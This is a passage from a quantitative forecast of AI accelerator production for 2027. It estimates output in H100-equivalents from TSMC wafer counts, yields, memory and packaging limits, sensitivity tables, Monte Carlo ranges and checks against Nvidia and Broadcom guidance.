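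| Nvidia Blackwell (5 nm family) | 130,000 | 19.2 | 2.5 million | 2.5 | 6.2 million |
| AMD MI400 (2 nm) | 30,000 | 61 | 1.8 million | 2.5 | 4.6 million |
| TSMC total | 1.07 million | | 17 million | | 86 million |
| SMIC, Samsung and Intel | | | | | 1 million |
| **World total** | | | | | **87 million** |

For Rubin, the calculation is 460,000 wafers × 59 dies per wafer × 50% die yield ÷ 2 dies per accelerator × 97% packaging yield × 8.8 H100-equivalents per accelerator.

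The AMD row and the row for Meta, Microsoft and others are among the weakest entries. The AMD row uses figures for the older MI355X, so its accelerator count is unreliable, though its H100e total may be about right. The other row is a placeholder for chips that few analysts track, including OpenAI's own accelerator, which Broadcom has begun to ship.

The third is the speed of Google's chips. TPU shipments averaged 2.5 H100e per chip in the third quarter of 2026, and the newest models are faster, so the table uses an assumed average of 3.5. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i in its latest quarter. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, called the chip's performance comparable to Rubin's or better. If that were true of 8-bit speed and every TPU sold in 2027 were an 8i, the world total would be 20 million H100e higher. But Tan has an interest in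 promoting a chip his company supplies, and by "performance" he could easily have meant speed at running models, which depends as much on memory as on arithmetic.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The results are in millions of H100e.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Result at low | Result at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
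| Part of AI's 3 nm wafers that carries accelerator dies | One third | Half | Two thirds | 62 | 112 |
| Yield of large 3 nm dies | 40% | 50% | 67% | 72 | 113 |
| TSMC's leading-edge wafers | 5.0 million | 6.1 million | 7.3 million | 72 | 104 |
| Nvidia's part of 3 nm accelerator wafers | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75 | 99 |
| H100e per TPU | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 83 | 93 |
| Lag from wafer to sale | 14 weeks | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 84 | 89 |
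| Packaging yield | 95% | 97% | 99% | 85 | 89 |
| Output of SMIC, Samsung and Intel | 0.5 million | 1 million | 3 million | 87 | 89 |

Total wafer output, which the method is named after, ranks only third among the inputs. Outsiders know least about the two inputs ranked above it, but TSMC and its customers know both. Disclosing either one would improve the forecast more than another year of work on TSMC's revenue.

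Nvidia's share affects the world total because a wafer of Rubin dies supplies about 126 H100e, compared with an average of 38 for the other 3 nm accelerators. If TSMC moved 50,000 wafers from Rubin to those other chips, the total would fall by more than 4 million H100e, although the number of accelerators would hardly change.

### Why the extreme cases are too extreme

Multiplying all the low values gives 33 million H100e, and multiplying all the high values gives 218 million. This range is so wide that it is nearly useless, and it is also misleading. Suppose each input has a 5% chance of falling below its low value. If the inputs are independent, the chance that the four most important ones all fall below their low values is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. Some inputs will be worse than expected and others better, so their errors partly cancel.

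A Monte Carlo simulation takes account of this. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer then draws one value for each input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. In one draw, TSMC might complete 5.5 million wafers, accelerators might take 60% of AI's 3 nm wafers, large dies might yield 55% and Nvidia might get 45% of the accelerator wafers. That draw gives 95 million H100e. The middle 90% of the results is the forecast range.

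Epoch AI uses this technique to estimate past chip production. Its *Methodology* describes 5th-percentile, median and 95th-percentile values for die sizes, yields and other specifications. When shares have to add up to 100%, such as the shares of AMD's unsold chips finished in each quarter, the model rescales them in every draw. A simulation of 2027 would need to rescale the shares of 3 nm wafers too, or some draws would allocate more wafers than TSMC makes.

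The shape of each distribution matters less than its width. A log-normal distribution suits quantities that can't fall below zero and whose errors are multiplicative, so that half the central value is as likely as double. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a switch to log-normal prices for AMD's and Google's chips, which had only a minor effect on the results.

If every input is roughly log-normal, a forecaster can estimate the simulation's answer by hand. For each input, let

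$$s_i = \frac{\ln(\text{result at high} \div \text{result at low})}{3.29}$$

The 3.29 is the width of a 90% range in standard deviations. This gives 0.18 for the accelerator part of AI's wafers, 0.14 for yield, 0.11 for wafer output, 0.08 for Nvidia's part and 0.04 for the other four inputs together. The combined spread is

$$s^2 = \sum_i s_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

where ρ is the correlation between two inputs. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. With no correlations, *s* is 0.27, and the 90% range runs from the central value divided by 1.56 to the central value multiplied by 1.56. That is 56 to 136 million H100e.

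However, two of the inputs, wafer output and AI's share of it, tend to rise and fall together. When AI chips are scarce, TSMC runs its factories harder and AI companies outbid other customers for wafers. A slump would lower both output and AI's share. A correlation of 0.5 between them widens the range to 53 to 144 million.

Another link has the opposite effect. SemiAnalysis's figures imply about 6.4 Rubins for each 3 nm wafer used for AI, counting the wafers for host processors and network chips. The lower the yield of Rubin dies, the more of those wafers must carry them to reach 6.4. Assuming a correlation of −0.5 between yield and the accelerator part narrows the range again, to 57 to 134 million. The two links nearly cancel, but both correlations are guesses, and a simulation that includes only one of them will give a range that is too wide or too narrow.

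### Memory and packaging limits

The central case requires enough high-bandwidth memory for 17 million accelerators. At 288 gigabytes each, and allowing for memory lost in failed packages, that is about 5.0 billion gigabytes, 17% more than the estimated supply in 2026. Memory makers could probably produce this much, so the central case does not need to be lowered.

Suppose HBM supply grows 35%, to 5.8 billion gigabytes. The limit is then

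$$0.97 \times \frac{5.8 \text{ billion}}{288} = 19.5 \text{ million accelerators}$$

or about 100 million H100e at the central mix of chips. Growth of only 18% would lower the limit to 87 million, exactly the central forecast, and growth of 58% would raise it to 117 million.

Packaging is slightly less restrictive. The central case would use about 1.4 million CoWoS wafers if every Rubin needed the largest package TSMC now makes, which fits nine to a wafer, and the other accelerators fitted 16 to a wafer. TSMC should have about 1.8 million CoWoS wafers available for accelerators in 2027, enough for roughly 110 million H100e.

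| Case | H100e before limits | Accelerators | H100e after limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs low | 33 million | 8 million | 33 million |
| Central | 87 million | 17 million | 87 million |
| All inputs high | 218 million | 34 million | About 130 million |

Either limit alone would cut the all-high case to about 130 million. That is above the limits for the central case because the all-high case has more Rubins, which provide more computing power per gigabyte of memory.

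In each run of the simulation, the forecaster also draws the HBM supply and takes the smaller of the wafer-based and memory-based totals. With HBM growth between 18% and 58%, the 90% range becomes about 57 to 107 million H100e. The top of the range falls by 27 million, but the bottom doesn't change because in those draws the factories make too few good dies to use up the memory.

Epoch AI's simulation of 2025 shows that the industry was already close to its supply limits. In about 5% of draws, the four designers used more HBM over the year than the world's estimated supply, while in almost no draws did they use more packaging than was available.

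### If every leading-edge wafer went to AI chips

TSMC's 6.1 million wafers could supply far more computing power if phones, laptops and other products got none. If 5 nm wafers carried Blackwell dies, 3 nm wafers carried Rubin dies and 2 nm wafers supplied at least as much computing power as 3 nm ones, a year's output would provide

$$2.7 \times 48 + 2.4 \times 126 + 1.0 \times 126 \approx 560 \text{ million H100e}$$

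with the wafers in millions. This is more than six times the central forecast, but no one could build these chips in 2027. The hundred million accelerators would need about seven times the HBM produced in 2026. They would also need host processors and network chips, which come from the same wafers. If those took half, the maximum would fall to 280 million.

The maximum is more useful for later years because it shows how much AI production could still grow by taking wafers from other products once there was enough memory and packaging. Production could now grow about sixfold this way, or threefold counting the supporting chips, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 100-fold in 2023.

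### From production to stock

The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Adding 27.5 million for 2026 and 87 million for 2027 gives about 135 million at the end of 2027, if no chips are retired. With the range for 2027 production, the stock would be between about 105 and 155 million.

Retiring old chips would change the total very little. If owners scrapped every chip sold before 2025, it would fall by only 7 million H100e. Nearly two thirds of the total would be less than a year old.

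That also means a large part of the stock might not be running yet. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of 2.8 kilowatts per Rubin, including its share of the data centre's power, the 6.6 million Rubins alone need 18 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *ai chip production* rates a B300 at 1,400 watts and a TPU v7 at 960. If these figures are doubled to cover the rest of the data centre, 2027's Blackwells and TPUs need about 14 gigawatts more. The total of 33 gigawatts is two thirds of the nearly 50 gigawatts that Patel expects to be under construction that year. Developers won't finish all of those sites in time, so some chips delivered late in 2027 probably won't have power until 2028.

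### Nvidia's guidance

Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. On 1 December its finance chief, Colette Kress, reaffirmed that outlook and said demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

Converting the guidance into chips requires an estimate of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion in the second and third quarters of fiscal 2027, and it forecasts $130 billion for the fourth. Interpolation gives about $81 billion for the first quarter, which brings the year's total to about $423 billion. Growth of 75% would raise that to $740 billion in fiscal 2028. If data centres still account for 93% of revenue, they would bring in about $690 billion.

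At the 2026 rate of $67,000 per GPU, this revenue would correspond to 10.3 million GPUs, or to 8.2 million if revenue per GPU rose by a quarter. The wafer method gives 9.1 million Nvidia GPUs, which implies revenue of $76,000 per GPU, 14% more than in 2026. That increase is easy to believe, because the forecast rise in HBM prices would alone add about $4,700 to the cost of each Rubin, and Shilov reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028.

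The agreement is encouraging because the guidance is based on orders and supply contracts, not wafer estimates. But the guidance is weak evidence of whether Nvidia will sell more chips or more expensive ones. If Nvidia raised revenue per GPU by 50%, the same guidance would imply only 6.9 million GPUs, and the central forecast would be about 16 million H100e too high.

### Forecasts for Google's chips

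Broadcom's outlook supports strong growth in TPUs. According to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, the company's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its latest quarter, and it expected $21.7 billion in the next. Broadcom CEO Hock Tan said the AI business might double in 2027. In the wafer forecast, the number of TPUs grows about 40% from 2026 to 2027 and their combined computing power doubles. This fits a doubling of revenue if Google pays about the same for each unit of computing power. If the price per unit falls, as it usually does, doubled revenue would imply more computing power than the forecast allows. Broadcom's total also includes networking chips and other customers' accelerators, so it is only a loose guide to TPUs.

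Announced data centres give a second check on the forecast. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic has arranged to use roughly 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. At 1.9 kilowatts per chip, that is about 1.8 million TPUs, nearly half of the 3.8 million in the forecast. Google could supply them in one year, but only by leaving its own services and other customers short. CRN reports a larger target of more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, which would take over 10 million chips at the same power per chip. Unless TPU production grows much faster in 2028, part of that capacity will arrive late.

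One TPU forecast is hard to reconcile with the wafer count. The investor-feed article *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* cites unnamed analysts who expect TPU shipments to rise from about 4.3 million in 2026 to over 35 million by 2028. At a constant growth rate, about 12 million TPUs would ship in 2027. At 13.6 per wafer, they would take 900,000 wafers, nearly every 3 nm accelerator wafer that TSMC can supply. If the 35 million is a running total for 2026 to 2028, the 2027 figure would still be about 9.5 million. Either number is possible only if many of the chips are much smaller than the TPU v7.

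### The trend in sales

Epoch AI's trend is 2.5-fold growth per year. Extending it from the 13.7 million H100e of 2025 gives 86 million in 2027, almost exactly the central forecast. Extending it from 27.5 million in 2026 gives 69 million.

The second calculation is the fairer comparison because it uses what is now known about 2026. The wafer forecast is 26% higher than its result, and Rubin accounts for the gap. In the years the trend covers, Nvidia's move from Hopper to Blackwell raised 8-bit speed per die by only about 26%, while Rubin raises it 3.5-fold. Epoch AI notes that recent signs of slower growth may reflect a lull between generations. If so, 2026 was a low point for the trend and 2027 should be above it. Giving the two methods equal weight yields a forecast of about 78 million H100-equivalents.

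The central case is also consistent with Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's output will stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese memory. The central case has Huawei at about 0.8 million H100e and Nvidia at 64 million, a ratio of 1.2%. Some of Huawei's chips in that case don't use HBM.

The 60 million H100e that Dean forecast for 2027 in the supplement to *AI 2027* is near the bottom of the range.

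### How a shock would enter the equation

If a disruption in Taiwan stopped TSMC's factories there from July to September, it would remove about a quarter of the wafers used for chips sold in 2027 and reduce the year's total by more than 20 million H100e. The loss would be larger if the stoppage also ruined partly finished wafers.

Because of the lag, a stoppage in November would come too late to affect the wafers for chips sold in December. But TSMC also does most of its packaging in Taiwan, so the dies already made for those chips could go unpackaged. In a long stoppage, yearly production would drop to whatever Arizona output other companies could package outside Taiwan, plus about a million H100e from the other foundries. The existing stock of chips, about 47.5 million H100e at the end of 2026, would keep running.

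**A fall in demand** would reduce AI's share of wafers, and might reduce total output too if phone and computer makers didn't take the wafers that AI companies gave up. Each percentage point of accelerators' share corresponds to about 4.5 million H100e in 2027, so a drop from 19% to 15% would reduce production by 18 million. Timing would again limit the effect, because orders cancelled in the second half of the year would mostly affect wafers for chips sold in 2028. Nvidia would also find it hard to cut back, because its commitments to suppliers and customers total $540 billion, according to Shilov. If sales weakened suddenly, production would at first continue and unsold chips would pile up, as H20s did in 2025.

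An export rule usually changes who gets the chips, and sometimes how fast they are, before it changes how many wafers TSMC processes. While demand exceeds supply, other buyers would take any chips that China couldn't buy. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the current quarter already excludes data-centre computing sales to China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

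A rule that permitted slower chips would have a larger effect on the total. If Nvidia used 5% of its Rubin dies for a version slowed as much as the H20, which kept only 15% of the H100's speed, the world total would fall by about 2.5 million H100e, with no change in the number of wafers. Tighter controls on memory or chipmaking tools would instead reduce SMIC's part of the total. Even stopping Chinese production completely would lower the world total by only about 1%.
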